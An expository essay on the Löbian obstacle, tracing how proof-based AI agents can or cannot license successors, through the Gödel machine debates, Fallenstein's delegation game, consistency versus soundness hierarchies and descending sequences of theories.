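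*AI reflection problem* opened with a post that was one response to the talk. Its author had tried several times to solve the problem, had been "badly wrong each time", and settled for a summary. One failed attempt was to trust proofs individually, by assuming that for every t and every P, if t is a proof of P, then P. A commenter showed that this amounts to the soundness schema. If some proof of P exists, applying the principle to that proof gives P, so Löb's theorem applies as before. The principle is provable when split into separate sentences, one for each particular t, but these are too weak to justify approving a successor.

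Another participant in the discussion objected that Wei Dai's equivalence test would let an AI copy its theorem prover but not its whole way of making decisions, because the AI would have to act on the assumption that it is consistent, which it could not justify.

Another complaint about the Gödel machine was that comparing new code with old leads to a "weird asymmetry" between the programs the machine would turn itself into and those it would hand over to in any other way. Suppose the machine can either rewrite itself into a faster version or build a second computer running that version and switch itself off, with much the same outcome. For the rewrite, the machine compares two programs that rely on the same proofs, so the reliability of those proofs may not affect the comparison. Building the computer is an ordinary action, so the machine has to show that what the computer does will be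 good. It might therefore make the rewrite but not build the computer.

The same asymmetry came up again in August 2012. Fallenstein had proposed a solution for a toy game in which programs decide whether to hand control to other programs, and soon had to replace the proof because of an error. Wei Dai answered with a different solution based on quining, which gives a program access to its own source code. The program can then recognise a successor as equivalent to itself and trust it for that reason. Yudkowsky replied that he and Herreshoff had considered solutions of this type, and that all of them treated "modify self" differently from "do something in environment". Such a program could not build a copy of itself out of transistors, because the special treatment would not apply to the copy.

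Yudkowsky's second objection was that a parent can easily trust a child when it knows in advance exactly what the child will do, but then the child cannot be smarter than the parent. One participant countered this by adding time limits to Fallenstein's game. In this version, the early programs have no time to compute what most of their successors will do, yet the quining solution still works, since one can prove two programs equivalent without running either. The reply seems right, but it does not answer the first objection, and it helps only with successors whose behaviour the parent can relate to its own by such a proof.

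Wei Dai also wondered whether the problem was a special case of logical uncertainty, the question of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that one can neither prove nor refute. An AI that could do this might choose between proof systems as a person would, by weighing what each can prove against the risk that it is inconsistent. Yudkowsky could not see how calling a result uncertain would resolve the Löbian issue. He had told the audience in 2011 that he and Herreshoff had looked for an answer in logical uncertainty and had not found one. Wei Dai replied that nobody had shown that Löb's theorem has a counterpart for probabilities.

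### Agents that build agents

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff developed their own account at two workshops. At the first, in November 2012, they worked with Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post from March 2013, reported progress on the probabilistic approach. It described a system that assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities, and can describe those probabilities almost exactly. A fixed-point theorem implied that such a consistent assignment exists, but gave no way to compute it. It was still unclear whether the system would solve "the Löb obstacle to self-modification", an early form of the name. The term "Löbian obstacle" appeared in the title of the draft that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff released in June 2013 and revised that October.

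At the second workshop, in April 2013, Yudkowsky restated the demand that a parent approve its child without working out the child's behaviour. Under this rule, the Vingean principle, the parent's proof may mention the child's actions and sensor readings only in general terms, as in "for every action the child might take", and may not go through them one at a time. One reason for the rule is the number of possible cases. A child with 30 yes-or-no sensors can receive more than a billion combinations of readings, and each further sensor doubles the number. A parent that had to check every combination separately could approve only children much smaller than itself.

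The June draft also stopped treating self-modification as different from building a separate machine. It describes a program that rewrites itself as one that builds a successor and then stops running, and that needs the same sort of proof for this as for any other action. This makes the 2004 proposals insufficient, because a parent must show that its successor's actions will serve the goal, and a proof that the two provers agree does not show this. When such approval succeeds, the resulting pattern is called "tiling". The glossary entry *tiling agents* describes it as an agent creating similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn.

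Readers of the draft asked why anyone should expect real AI systems to resemble this model. One said that the Chinese economy would be just as good a model of a self-improving AI. Yudkowsky answered that he and Herreshoff wanted to describe a way of making decisions that an agent could pass on intact to its successors, and had started by "inventing a simple formalism and confronting a crisp difficulty". They were not claiming that the difficulty would block AI, or that their formalism would suit a real one. He compared the work to explaining how a computer with unlimited time could play perfect chess. That explanation is far from a chess program that runs on real hardware, but someone who cannot give it does not yet understand the game well enough to write such a program.

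He also argued that anyone who could not solve such simple problems must be very far from building a stable self-modifying AI. One otherwise sympathetic reader thought this claim was too strong, and that studying reflective reasoning in general might be more productive than working on the obstacle directly. Other critics expected that whoever built advanced AI would solve the problem along the way.

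The draft left open how a self-modifying agent should choose when it has to reason with probabilities. Yudkowsky found fault with each rule he considered. An agent with limited computing power cannot find the best possible action, and a rule that accepts any good enough action is too weak. Yudkowsky thought Schmidhuber's rule for replacing one program with another was underspecified.

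## Trusting that a theory is consistent and trusting that it is true

The licensing argument used the soundness schema for the successor's theory. Consistency is only the instance of that schema for the sentence 0 = 1, and a consistent theory can still prove false sentences. Short accounts of the Löbian obstacle often say instead that a parent would have to prove its successor's theory consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out if both use the same theory. Fallenstein and Soares also put it this way when they apply the obstacle to the Gödel machine. Whether a proof of consistency is enough for the parent depends on the goal. It can be enough if the goal is that a boiler never bursts, but not if the goal is that a valve eventually opens.

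### "Never" and "sooner or later"

Call a fact checkable if a computer can settle it by a calculation whose length one can bound in advance. "17 is prime" is checkable, and so is "the number n codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". Two kinds of sentence put a single phrase in front of such a fact:

- A Π1 sentence (read "pi-one") has the form "for every n, a checkable fact about n holds".
- A Σ1 sentence ("sigma-one") has the form "for some n, a checkable fact about n holds".

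The claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes is Π1, because for each even number there are only finitely many pairs to try. "This program stops" is Σ1, because it means that for some n the program has stopped after n steps. The consistency of T is Π1, because it means that no number n codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T. The inconsistency of T is Σ1, since the negation of a Π1 sentence is always Σ1, and vice versa.

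One example is enough to establish a Σ1 sentence, and T can carry out any calculation, so T proves every true Σ1 sentence by checking an example. A Π1 sentence can be refuted by one counterexample, but T has no similar method for proving the true ones. Some of them, such as the sentence stating T's consistency, have no proof in T.

### What consistency guarantees

If T is consistent, every Π1 sentence that T proves is true. To see why, suppose T proves "for every n, P(n)", where P(n) is checkable, but the sentence is false. Then P fails for some number, say 5,000. A finite calculation shows this, so T proves that P(5,000) is false. But T also proves P(5,000), as a special case of the general sentence, so T is inconsistent.

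The converse also holds, because an inconsistent theory proves 0 = 1, which can be written as a false Π1 sentence by adding a redundant "for every n" in front. A theory is therefore consistent exactly when all its Π1 theorems are true.

An agent can use this fact only if it can prove it, and the proof needs no more than PA. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, gives the reasoning in a few lines. If a Π1 sentence φ has a counterexample, PA can show that a proof of "not φ" exists, namely the one that names the counterexample and checks it. So if T also proves φ, T is inconsistent. Written out, for every Π1 sentence φ:

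PA ⊢ (T is consistent) → (□_T φ → φ).

A parent that can prove T consistent can also prove each instance of the soundness schema for T's Π1 sentences, so it can license a successor if the sentences b → G are Π1.

Suppose, for example, that A0 will control the boiler's valve and that the goal G is for the pressure to stay below the limit at every step. T contains a program that simulates the boiler and A0 together from a known starting state. Whether the pressure is below the limit at step n is then checkable: run the simulation for n steps and look. G is Π1, and so is "if A0 ever does b, then G", since it says that for every pair of steps m and n, if A0 does b at step m, the pressure is below the limit at step n. (One number can code the pair.)

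Suppose A0 found a proof in T that a certain valve setting is safe, chose that setting, and the boiler exceeded its limit at step 5,000. Those 5,000 steps could be written out as a proof in T that the limit was exceeded. T would then be inconsistent, because it would prove both that the setting is safe and that it is not. A parent that has proved T consistent can therefore rule this out for every setting, without knowing which one A0 will choose. Fallenstein's example of such a goal is "do not destroy the world".

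The statement in the register example is also Π1. Because 3 times 5 is not 12, "if A0 writes 3 and 5, then G" amounts to "A0 never writes 3 and 5". That is why the consistency of T was enough in the earlier argument to show that A0 would not write those numbers.

The guarantee holds only if T can calculate what happens at step 5,000, so Fallenstein assumes a computable world in which only a limited amount of computation can happen before any given time. T's description of the boiler must also be complete and correct. Suppose it includes the axiom "the burner is off" when the burner is on. T remains consistent, because nothing in arithmetic contradicts this axiom, but it may prove that a setting is safe when that setting will burst the boiler. If the description omits the burner, T cannot do the calculation that would disprove a false claim of safety.

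Chance is less of a problem, as long as a program can compute the probabilities. Even a goal of earning as much as possible can lead to Π1 claims. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent that adds up its expected utility over all future steps, giving later steps smaller weights so that the weights have a finite sum. Suppose the weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and each step brings a utility between 0 and 1. If a proposed action brings 1, 0 and 1 in its first three steps, its weighted total so far is 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. All later steps together can add at most 0.125, so the action is worth at most 0.75. If the fallback's weighted total has reached 0.8 by some step, the action is worse.

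The claim that the action is *at least as good* as the fallback means that no such calculation shows the action to be worse, wherever one cuts off the two sums. Each choice of cut-off points gives a finite calculation with fractions, so the claim is Π1. Schmidhuber's machine needs a proof that switching is strictly better, and such a proof also shows that switching is at least as good. So with utilities of this kind, a machine that relied on a merely consistent theory could at worst make a switch that gained nothing.

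### A consistent theory that proves something false

Let U be PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent", meaning that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. Anyone who thinks PA is consistent must think this axiom is false. Yet if PA is consistent, so is U. If U were inconsistent, PA would prove the negation of the new axiom, which is the statement that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove that statement if it is consistent.

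Suppose a program checks the numbers in order and stops if it finds one that codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. The program runs forever, but U proves that it stops.

For any bound one names, such as a million, U proves by calculation that the program does not stop at any number below it. These results do not contradict the axiom that the program stops at some number, because a proof of a contradiction would have to combine infinitely many of them, and a proof is finite. Because U contains PA and proves PA inconsistent, it also proves another falsehood, that U itself is inconsistent.

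Now give U to a successor in the register world. Suppose the owner no longer accepts empty registers and wants numbers with sum 8 and product 12 written sooner or later, with no deadline. A0 can write 2 and 6 at once, or it can follow this plan:

Search for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. When the search ends, write 2 and 6.

U proves that the plan works. In U, the extra axiom implies that the search ends, and A0's code then writes the numbers, so the registers hold 2 and 6 at some time. A0's criterion of action does not favor acting sooner, so if A0 considers this plan before it considers writing the numbers directly, it starts the search and never writes anything. The owner does not get the $20, even though A0 followed its rule exactly and its theory is consistent.

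A parent that checked only for consistency would have approved this successor. The parent's theory, PA with the axiom "PA is consistent", can prove U consistent by repeating the argument above. It also proves that the search never ends and that A0's proof therefore leads to a false conclusion. So a parent that had to prove that A0's actions reach the goal would not approve the successor.

U does no such harm when the goal is that something never happens. Because U is consistent, all its Π1 theorems are true. If it proves that a valve setting keeps a correctly described boiler below its limit forever, the setting does so. However, U can prove that something will happen when it won't.

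The parent could remove this particular danger by requiring every proof to include a deadline. If the deadline is a million steps, U proves by calculation that A0 is still searching at that point, and since U is consistent, it cannot also prove that A0 writes 2 and 6 in time. In principle this requirement excludes no plan that really works, because such a plan delivers the numbers at some definite step, and T can prove that it does by calculating each step. But a successor may need to do much of the work before it can name the step, and the parent wanted to avoid doing such work before approving an action.

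### The ladder from consistency to soundness

Consistency is the first in a series of increasingly strong properties. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, call a theory T n-consistent if it remains consistent after adding any true Πn sentence. A Π2 sentence has the form "for every m, there is an n such that a checkable fact about m and n holds". A Σ2 sentence starts with "there is an m such that for every n" instead, and higher numbers add more alternations of "every" and "some". A theory is Σ1-sound if every Σ1 sentence it proves is true, and soundness for the other classes is defined the same way.

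| What the parent knows about T | Theorems of T it can then rely on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T is consistent | Π1 | The pressure never exceeds the limit. |
| T is 1-consistent | Σ1 and Π2 | The valve opens at some time. Every alarm gets a response at some time. |
| T is 2-consistent | Σ2 and Π3 | From some time on, the pressure stays below the limit. |
| the soundness schema for T | all arithmetical sentences | Any claim about the boiler that T can express. |

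The row for 1-consistency follows from two short arguments, which show that T is 1-consistent exactly when it is Σ1-sound. If T proves a false Σ1 sentence, such as "the search ends", then the negation, "the search never ends", is a true Π1 sentence. Adding it to T produces a contradiction, so T is not 1-consistent. Conversely, if adding a true Π1 sentence to T produces a contradiction, then T proves the negation of that sentence, which is a false Σ1 sentence, so T is not Σ1-sound.

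If T is Σ1-sound, every Π2 sentence it proves is also true. For example, if T proves that every alarm gets a response at some time, it also proves this separately for alarm 1, alarm 2 and so on. Each of those is a Σ1 sentence and therefore true, so the general claim is true as well. Łełyk and Walsh state that, for every n, a theory is n-consistent exactly when it is Σn-sound, and exactly when it is Πn+1-sound.

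U is consistent but not 1-consistent, so the two properties differ. They also differ in what it takes to prove them. Let S be PA with the axiom "PA is consistent". S obviously proves that PA is consistent, but it does not prove that PA is Σ1-sound, and the waiting plan again provides the instance that fails:

If PA proves that the search ends, then the search ends.

Suppose S proved this sentence. S also proves that the search never ends, since its extra axiom amounts to that. S would then prove that PA does not prove that the search ends. But S is inconsistent only if PA refutes the extra axiom, which means proving that the search ends. S would therefore prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. If PA is sound, both PA and the extra axiom are true, so S is consistent and does not prove the sentence.

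The definition in Łełyk and Walsh gives the same result more quickly. "PA is consistent" is a Π1 sentence. If it is true and PA is 1-consistent, then PA remains consistent when this sentence is added, so S is consistent. A proof in S that PA is 1-consistent would therefore give a proof in S that S is consistent. The same argument works at higher levels because "T is n-consistent" is a Πn+1 sentence. For a sound T, adding the axiom that T is n-consistent is never enough to prove that T is (n+1)-consistent.

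A parent that reasons in S can therefore license a successor that uses PA to keep the boiler's pressure down. It cannot use the same general argument for a successor that has to open a valve sooner or later, because it cannot rule out that the successor will find a proof in PA that the search ends and then wait forever for it to end. If PA is sound, it has no such proof, but the parent's extra axiom is too weak to show this.

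For any fixed n, a single sentence can express that T is n-consistent, because arithmetic can define truth for sentences with a limited number of quantifier alternations. The soundness schema needs infinitely many axioms, because arithmetic cannot define truth for all its sentences at once.

### No theory proves even the lowest property about itself

An agent with a consistent theory T cannot prove what it needs to license a successor that also uses T, even if its goal is only that something never happens. For that goal, the agent needs only the soundness schema for Π1 sentences, but this includes the instance for 0 = 1. That instance is equivalent to the consistency of T, which a consistent T cannot prove. Since 0 = 1 is also a Σ1 sentence, a Π2 sentence and so on, T cannot prove the stronger forms of its own soundness either.

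With a modest goal, the parent has to add only one axiom to T, "T is consistent", whereas an unrestricted goal would require the whole soundness schema for T. The parent's theory is still stronger than its successor's, which raises the question of what happens after many generations.

Fallenstein and Soares point out that the missing proof of consistency causes a second difficulty for the Gödel machine. To prove that a switch is *strictly* better, the machine must prove an upper limit on what its present code will achieve. If its theory were inconsistent, every proposal would have a valid proof, and the untrusted suggester might happen to find one for the best possible policy. The present code would then adopt that policy, and no switch could be strictly better. The machine cannot rule out this possibility in its own theory, so it cannot prove that any switch is an improvement.

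### Acting on the assumption of one's own consistency

If an agent cannot prove that its theory is consistent, perhaps it can simply assume so when it decides what to do. People sometimes credit this idea to Wei Dai, whose proposal in 2004 was only to test whether the old and new provers have the same theorems. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would also need an assumption that its proofs are reliable, and several years later a commenter spelled out one such assumption. To act on Wei Dai's proof, the machine would have to follow a rule like this:

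Do b only after finding a proof in T of "if T is consistent, then b → G".

A proof in T that assumes "T is consistent" is the same as a proof in the theory T plus the axiom "T is consistent". An agent with the new rule is therefore an ordinary proof-based agent that uses this extended theory.

If the goal is that something never happens, the rule lets the agent license a successor that acts on ordinary proofs in T, because T's Π1 theorems are true if T is consistent. For example, the agent could replace its theorem prover with a faster one for the same theory and show that the new prover's results about safety are correct.

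But as the commenter pointed out, the rule does not let the agent approve a copy of itself. The copy acts on proofs of "if T is consistent, then b → G", which is equivalent to "either some number codes a contradiction in T or b → G holds". This sentence is generally not Π1, even if b → G is, so the consistency of T does not guarantee that the sentence is true when T proves it.

The new rule can fail badly with a theory like U, which proves its own inconsistency. U therefore proves "if U is consistent, then φ" for every φ, since a conditional with a refutable "if" part is a theorem. Under the original criterion, an A0 that used U would never write 3 and 5, because "if A0 writes 3 and 5, then G" is Π1 and U proves no false Π1 sentences. Under the new rule, A0 could find a proof for any pair of numbers, so it would write whichever pair it considered first. With such a theory, the rule meant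 to give the agent more confidence in its proofs removes a protection that the original criterion provided.

To approve a copy of itself, the parent would have to show that T, unlike U, does not prove its own inconsistency. This is equivalent to showing that T with the added axiom "T is consistent" is consistent. The parent is in effect using this extended theory, so by Gödel's second theorem it cannot prove that the theory is consistent.

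The commenter gave a slightly different reason, which was that the machine cannot prove that actions which are good if it is consistent are also good without that condition. This is true but does not establish the objection, because the parent follows the same rule and may assume that T is consistent while it examines the copy. The objection succeeds because the parent cannot show that the copy is safe even with that assumption. A stronger assumption does not remove the problem. If the parent also assumes that T together with the first assumption is consistent, it can approve an agent that makes only the first assumption, but not one that makes both.

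If an agent's theory includes the assumption that the *entire* theory is consistent, including that assumption, then the theory is inconsistent, just as it would be if it included its own soundness schema. Another suggestion was to assume the consistency of an idealized version of the agent with unlimited computing power. This changes nothing if the idealized version uses the same axioms. A faster program might find a contradiction that a slower one would never reach, but whether the theory is consistent depends on all its possible proofs, however long.

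Yudkowsky had met a similar difficulty in the repair he proposed in 2004, which used a separate test for accepting new verifiers. For the machine to keep replacing its verifier this way after the first switch, the new theory must contain its own test for accepting the next verifier. The old machine would then have to prove that the new theory, together with its test, fits inside the old theory together with the old test. Yudkowsky noted that this would require new mathematics, which he had not found in Schmidhuber's paper or in anything else he had read on formal systems that reason about themselves.

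## How trust shrinks from one generation to the next

Each successor needs a weaker theory than its parent. Designers can plan for this by stacking theories so that each one proves the theory below it sound, and starting the first agent high in the stack. Every generation then moves down at least one level, until an agent at the bottom has no level left for its successor.

### A stack of theories

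T+0 is the theory T itself. T+1 is T together with the soundness schema for T, T+2 is T+1 together with the soundness schema for T+1, and so on. If T is sound, every theory in the sequence is sound, because each step adds only true sentences.

The schema needs one refinement here. So far it has been a collection of separate sentences □φ → φ. In the stack, φ may also contain a variable, so that the schema includes sentences of the form

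for every number x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x).

Logicians call this uniform reflection. A parent needs it when its successor has infinitely many options, because a finite proof cannot include a separate sentence for each one. Uniform reflection implies each of those separate sentences, so Löb's theorem restricts it in the same way.

If T+n is consistent, an agent that uses it can license an agent that uses T+m by the general argument exactly when m is below n. One direction is immediate. If m is below n, T+n already contains the soundness schema for T+m, because that schema came in at level m + 1. For the other direction, suppose m is equal to n or higher. Every proof in T+n is then also a proof in T+m, and T+n can prove this. If T+n also proved the soundness schema for T+m, it could reason for any φ:

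□_T+n φ → □_T+m φ → φ.

T+n would then prove its own soundness schema, and by Löb's theorem it would be inconsistent.

### Fallenstein's game

In *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, Fallenstein turned the stack into a game. The player starts with a score of 1. In each round the opponent, Professor Quirrell from the Harry Potter books, presents a computer program along with its source code, and the player has three options:

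- take the winnings, which ends the game;
- double down, which doubles the score and leads to another round;
- self-destruct, which ends the game and loses the score.

The player chooses only in the first round. In each later round, the program that Quirrell presented in the previous round chooses whether to accept a new one. Quirrell will cause a self-destruction if he can. A program is therefore safe only if it never self-destructs, never accepts a program that does, never accepts a program that would accept such a program, and so on.

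The program AI(n) goes through the first 3^^^3 theorems of PA+n, a finite number too large to write out. If one of them states that the new program is safe, AI(n) doubles down. Otherwise it takes the winnings.

Suppose AI(7) is in control and Quirrell presents AI(6). PA+7 proves from the source code that AI(6) never self-destructs and that it accepts a program only if PA+6 proves the program safe. By the soundness schema for PA+6, any such program is safe. AI(6) is therefore safe, so AI(7) doubles down. AI(7) does not have to examine AI(6)'s successors, because AI(6) will have proved them safe before accepting them. If Quirrell instead presents a copy of AI(7), the same argument needs the soundness schema for PA+7, which PA+7 lacks, so AI(7) takes the winnings.

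Even if Quirrell presents the programs in the best order, the doubling stops. The player accepts AI(7), which brings the score to 2. AI(7) then accepts AI(6), AI(6) accepts AI(5), and so on until AI(1) accepts AI(0), which brings the score to 256. AI(0) uses plain PA, with no soundness schema for any theory in the stack, so AI(0) takes the winnings when Quirrell presents another AI(n).

AI(0) can still accept some programs. PA proves by inspection that a program which always takes its winnings is safe. PA also proves the soundness schema for any finite selection of its own axioms, so AI(0) could accept a program that relies on a fixed part of PA. Because AI(0) will only ever look at a limited number of theorems, PA could in principle prove it safe by going through all of them, but Fallenstein does not expect a proof that simulates AI(0) to be short enough for AI(0) to find.

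Running out of levels need not be a practical problem. An agent that starts at PA+1,000,000 and rewrites itself every second reaches the bottom in less than twelve days, but PA+10¹⁰⁰ takes hardly more room to write down, and its levels would outlast any machine. Trust still decreases at every rewrite, though, and even an agent at level 10¹⁰⁰ refuses a successor at its own level, whereas Yudkowsky's 2011 question was about a successor that keeps all of its parent's mathematics.

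### Levels beyond every finite number

The stack can extend beyond the finite levels. Ordinals are numbers for positions in a line, and they continue past the whole numbers. The first ordinal after 0, 1, 2 and all the other whole numbers is ω, which has infinitely many positions before it. It is followed by ω+1, ω+2 and so on, then ω·2, and later by ω·3, ω², ω^ω and towers of ω of any finite height. The first ordinal beyond all those towers is ε₀, pronounced "epsilon zero".

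Counting down through the ordinals always ends after finitely many steps, even though counting up from 0 can go on forever. No ordinal comes immediately before ω, so the first step down from ω has to jump to some whole number. If it lands on 1,000, at most 1,000 steps remain.

Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) define such a stack in general in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*. For any ordinal α above 0, T+α is T plus the soundness schemas for all theories at lower levels. T+ω therefore combines all the finite levels, and T+(ω+1) adds the soundness schema for T+ω. A program has to store an ordinal as a string of symbols and compare it with others, which is easy for ordinals below ε₀ and possible for many larger ones.

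An agent at level ω can approve a successor at level 5 or level 1,000,000, but it has to specify the level. It cannot approve a successor that will choose its own level later, once it knows how many generations it needs. To do that, the agent would have to prove in T+ω the single sentence "for every n, T+n is sound". T+ω cannot prove even the weaker claim that every T+n is consistent. A proof in T+ω has finitely many lines, so it uses axioms from only finitely many levels and is already a proof in some T+n. If T+ω proved that every T+n is consistent, it would therefore prove its own consistency.

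| Parent's level | Possible levels for the successor | When the chain's maximum length is settled |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 to 6 | at the start: seven successors |
| ω | any finite level | at the first step |
| ω+1 | ω or any finite level | at the second step at the latest |
| ω·2 | ω+n for any n, or any finite level | on the step down from ω at the latest |

Higher ordinals let the agents postpone the choice more times, but every chain still ends because the levels form a descending sequence of ordinals, which must be finite. The hierarchy also has no natural stopping point. A commenter on Fallenstein's game considered PA+ω trustworthy but saw nothing special about it, since one could just as well add the axiom that PA+ω is consistent.

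### What a generation loses

With each step down, an agent loses a level and can also prove less mathematics. For example, PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, which PA itself does not prove. A boiler program might have no use for statements about proofs, so Yudkowsky and Herreshoff chose an example about ordinary whole numbers.

A Goodstein sequence, named after the logician Reuben Goodstein, starts with any number written in powers of 2, with the exponents also written that way. The number 4, for instance, is 2². Changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next number, 3³ − 1 = 26. The next step writes 26 in powers of 3, changes every 3 to a 4 and subtracts 1 again, and later steps continue the pattern. The sequence begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, 109. It grows for an enormous number of steps but eventually falls to 0. The total number of steps has more than 120 million digits.

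Rathjen (2014), in *Goodstein's theorem revisited*, retells Goodstein's 1944 proof that every such sequence reaches 0. One replaces the base with ω in each term:

| Base | Term | Term written in its base | With ω for the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

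Changing the base makes the number much larger but does not change the ordinal, and subtracting 1 lowers the ordinal. The ordinals in the last column therefore keep falling as long as the sequence has not reached 0. Since ordinals cannot fall forever, the sequence must reach 0.

"The Goodstein sequence that starts at 4 reaches 0" is a true Σ1 sentence, so PA proves it by calculation, at least in principle. The same holds for every other starting number. But Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove that *every* Goodstein sequence reaches 0.

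The 2013 draft relied on the claim that PA+1 proves Goodstein's theorem, but marked it as still to be checked. The claim is correct. Freund (2020), in *A mathematical commitment without computational strength*, cites a theorem of Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy that adding the soundness schema for PA, in the form with a variable, is equivalent to adding induction up to ε₀. This induction implies that no sequence of ordinals below ε₀ that is definable in arithmetic can decrease forever. The ordinals in Goodstein's proof all lie below ε₀, so PA+1 can carry out the proof.

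One can also see where the soundness schema comes in. For each tower of ω, PA proves that no Goodstein sequence whose ordinals start below that tower can go on forever. PA can also prove that it has such a proof for every tower. Every starting number has an ordinal below some tower, so PA proves:

for every number m, PA proves that the sequence starting at m reaches 0.

The soundness schema allows PA+1 to remove the words "PA proves" from this sentence, and what is left is the general statement.

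PA+1 could not prove Goodstein's theorem if its schema □φ → φ were restricted to sentences φ with no free variable. If PA proves φ, it already proves □φ → φ. If PA does not prove φ, then "PA does not prove φ" is a true Π1 sentence, and □φ → φ follows from it. The restricted schema therefore adds no more to PA than a collection of true Π1 sentences would. As Freund explains, adding true Π1 sentences never enables a theory to prove that more computable functions always give an answer. PA cannot prove this of the function that takes m to the length of its Goodstein sequence, because the function grows too fast.

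Suppose a controller lets its user enter any number, runs the Goodstein sequence from that number down to 0 and then opens a valve. A parent that uses PA+1 can prove that the valve eventually opens, whatever number the user enters. Its successor, which uses PA, can prove this for any particular number, but can't prove the general statement that it holds for all numbers. If the successor's goal requires the valve to open in every case, the successor has to reject a controller that its parent would have approved.

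Nobody would build such a controller, and the loss of mathematics may matter little in practice. Freund notes that a substantial part of contemporary mathematics fits into rather weak axiom systems. An agent can also start from set theory instead of PA, so that every theory in its stack proves Goodstein's theorem. Its successors still lose something at each step, but the examples are further from anything a machine would need.

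### An endless list of theories

Chains in the stack end because the levels have a bottom. Designers might therefore try a list of theories that goes down forever:

V₀, V₁, V₂, and so on, where each Vₙ is PA plus the soundness schema for Vₙ₊₁.

The diagonal lemma again makes the definition legitimate, although it looks circular because each theory refers to the next and none can be defined first. An agent with V₀ could license one with V₁, which could license one with V₂, and so on without end.

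Every theory in the list is inconsistent because the definitions differ only in their index. Adding 1 to every index in a V₀ proof gives a V₁ proof, since each axiom of V₀ about V₁ becomes an axiom of V₁ about V₂, and the axioms of PA stay the same. A proof of 0 = 1 in V₀ would therefore give a proof of 0 = 1 in V₁, so if V₁ is consistent, V₀ is too. V₀ proves this implication, and it also proves that V₁ is consistent. It therefore proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. The same argument applies to every other theory in the list.

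This argument is a little informal, because a sentence can refer to one of the theories without showing its index. Löb's theorem gives the same conclusion without rewriting any proofs. Let A be the sentence "every Vₙ is inconsistent", and suppose PA proves A. Each Vₙ contains PA, so it proves that Vₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. By its soundness schema, Vₙ also proves that Vₙ₊₁ is consistent, so Vₙ is inconsistent. Since n was arbitrary, A holds. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □A → A. By Löb's theorem PA proves A, and since PA is sound, every theory in the list is inconsistent.

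The second argument applies to many other lists, because it requires only that the theories contain PA and that PA proves that each of them proves the next one consistent. No computer program can list consistent theories that meet both conditions. Łełyk and Walsh credit this general result to Harvey Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay.

Herreshoff's guarded sequence avoids the collapse by making the list end if set theory turns out to be inconsistent. Vₙ contains the soundness schema for Vₙ₊₁ only if no number up to n codes a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF, the usual axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice. Otherwise Vₙ is just PA. If ZF is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, the list never ends, and each Vₙ can confirm by a finite check that its own schema is in place. PA cannot prove that *all* the checks will succeed, so the argument about A no longer works. However, every theory in the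 list proves a falsehood, namely that ZF is inconsistent. To see why, suppose PA proves that every theory in the list proves ZF inconsistent. Then Vₙ proves that Vₙ₊₁ proves it, and if Vₙ has the soundness schema, it can conclude that ZF is inconsistent. If Vₙ lacks the schema, some number up to n codes a contradiction in ZF, which Vₙ can verify by calculation. Vₙ proves ZF inconsistent in both cases, and Löb's theorem completes the argument as before.

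An agent with such a theory could adopt the plan "search for a contradiction in ZF, then write 2 and 6" and never write anything. Visser had described an endless list of this type before the 2013 draft, in *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles* (1988). He contrasted descending lists, which "rest on presumption", with stacks that grow upward, which one can think of as the result of continued reflection. Łełyk and Walsh reconstruct his result using the same test for contradictions in ZF. They show that the theories are consistent if ZF is, and note that none is 1-consistent.

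### Which endless lists are possible

Could a cleverer list avoid the falsehood? Pakhomov and Walsh proved that it could not. In terms of the ladder from consistency to soundness, their theorem reads:

No computer program can list an infinite sequence of theories in which the first is 2-consistent and each proves the next one 2-consistent.

The soundness schema for a theory implies that the theory is 2-consistent, and every sound theory is 2-consistent. The theorem therefore rules out any computable infinite list of theories in which the first is sound and each proves the soundness schema for the next.

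Their proof drops the first theory, much as the index shift did. Suppose for simplicity that all the theories contain PA, and let E be the sentence stating that such a list exists. In PA+E, one can reason as follows:

1. Take a list V₀, V₁, V₂, ... as described by E and remove V₀. In the remaining list, each theory still proves the next one 2-consistent. This is a true Π2 sentence, since it states that for every theory in the list a certain proof exists.
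2. V₀ is 2-consistent, so it stays consistent when we add this sentence to it.
3. V₀ also proves that V₁, the first theory of the shortened list, is 2-consistent.
4. V₀ with the added sentence is therefore a consistent theory that proves E. Since it contains PA, the theory PA+E is consistent.

PA+E thus proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent, so PA refutes E, and no such list exists.

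Mere 1-consistency would not be enough for this argument, because step 2 adds a Π2 sentence. Endless lists do exist at the two lower levels, as *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) also records in its survey of the subject:

| What each theory proves about the next | Is there an endless computable list? |
|---|---|
| It is consistent. | Yes, even one whose theories are all sound |
| It is 1-consistent. | Yes, with theories that are all 1-consistent |
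| It is 2-consistent. | No, if the first theory is 2-consistent |
| The full soundness schema holds for it. | No, if the first theory is 2-consistent |

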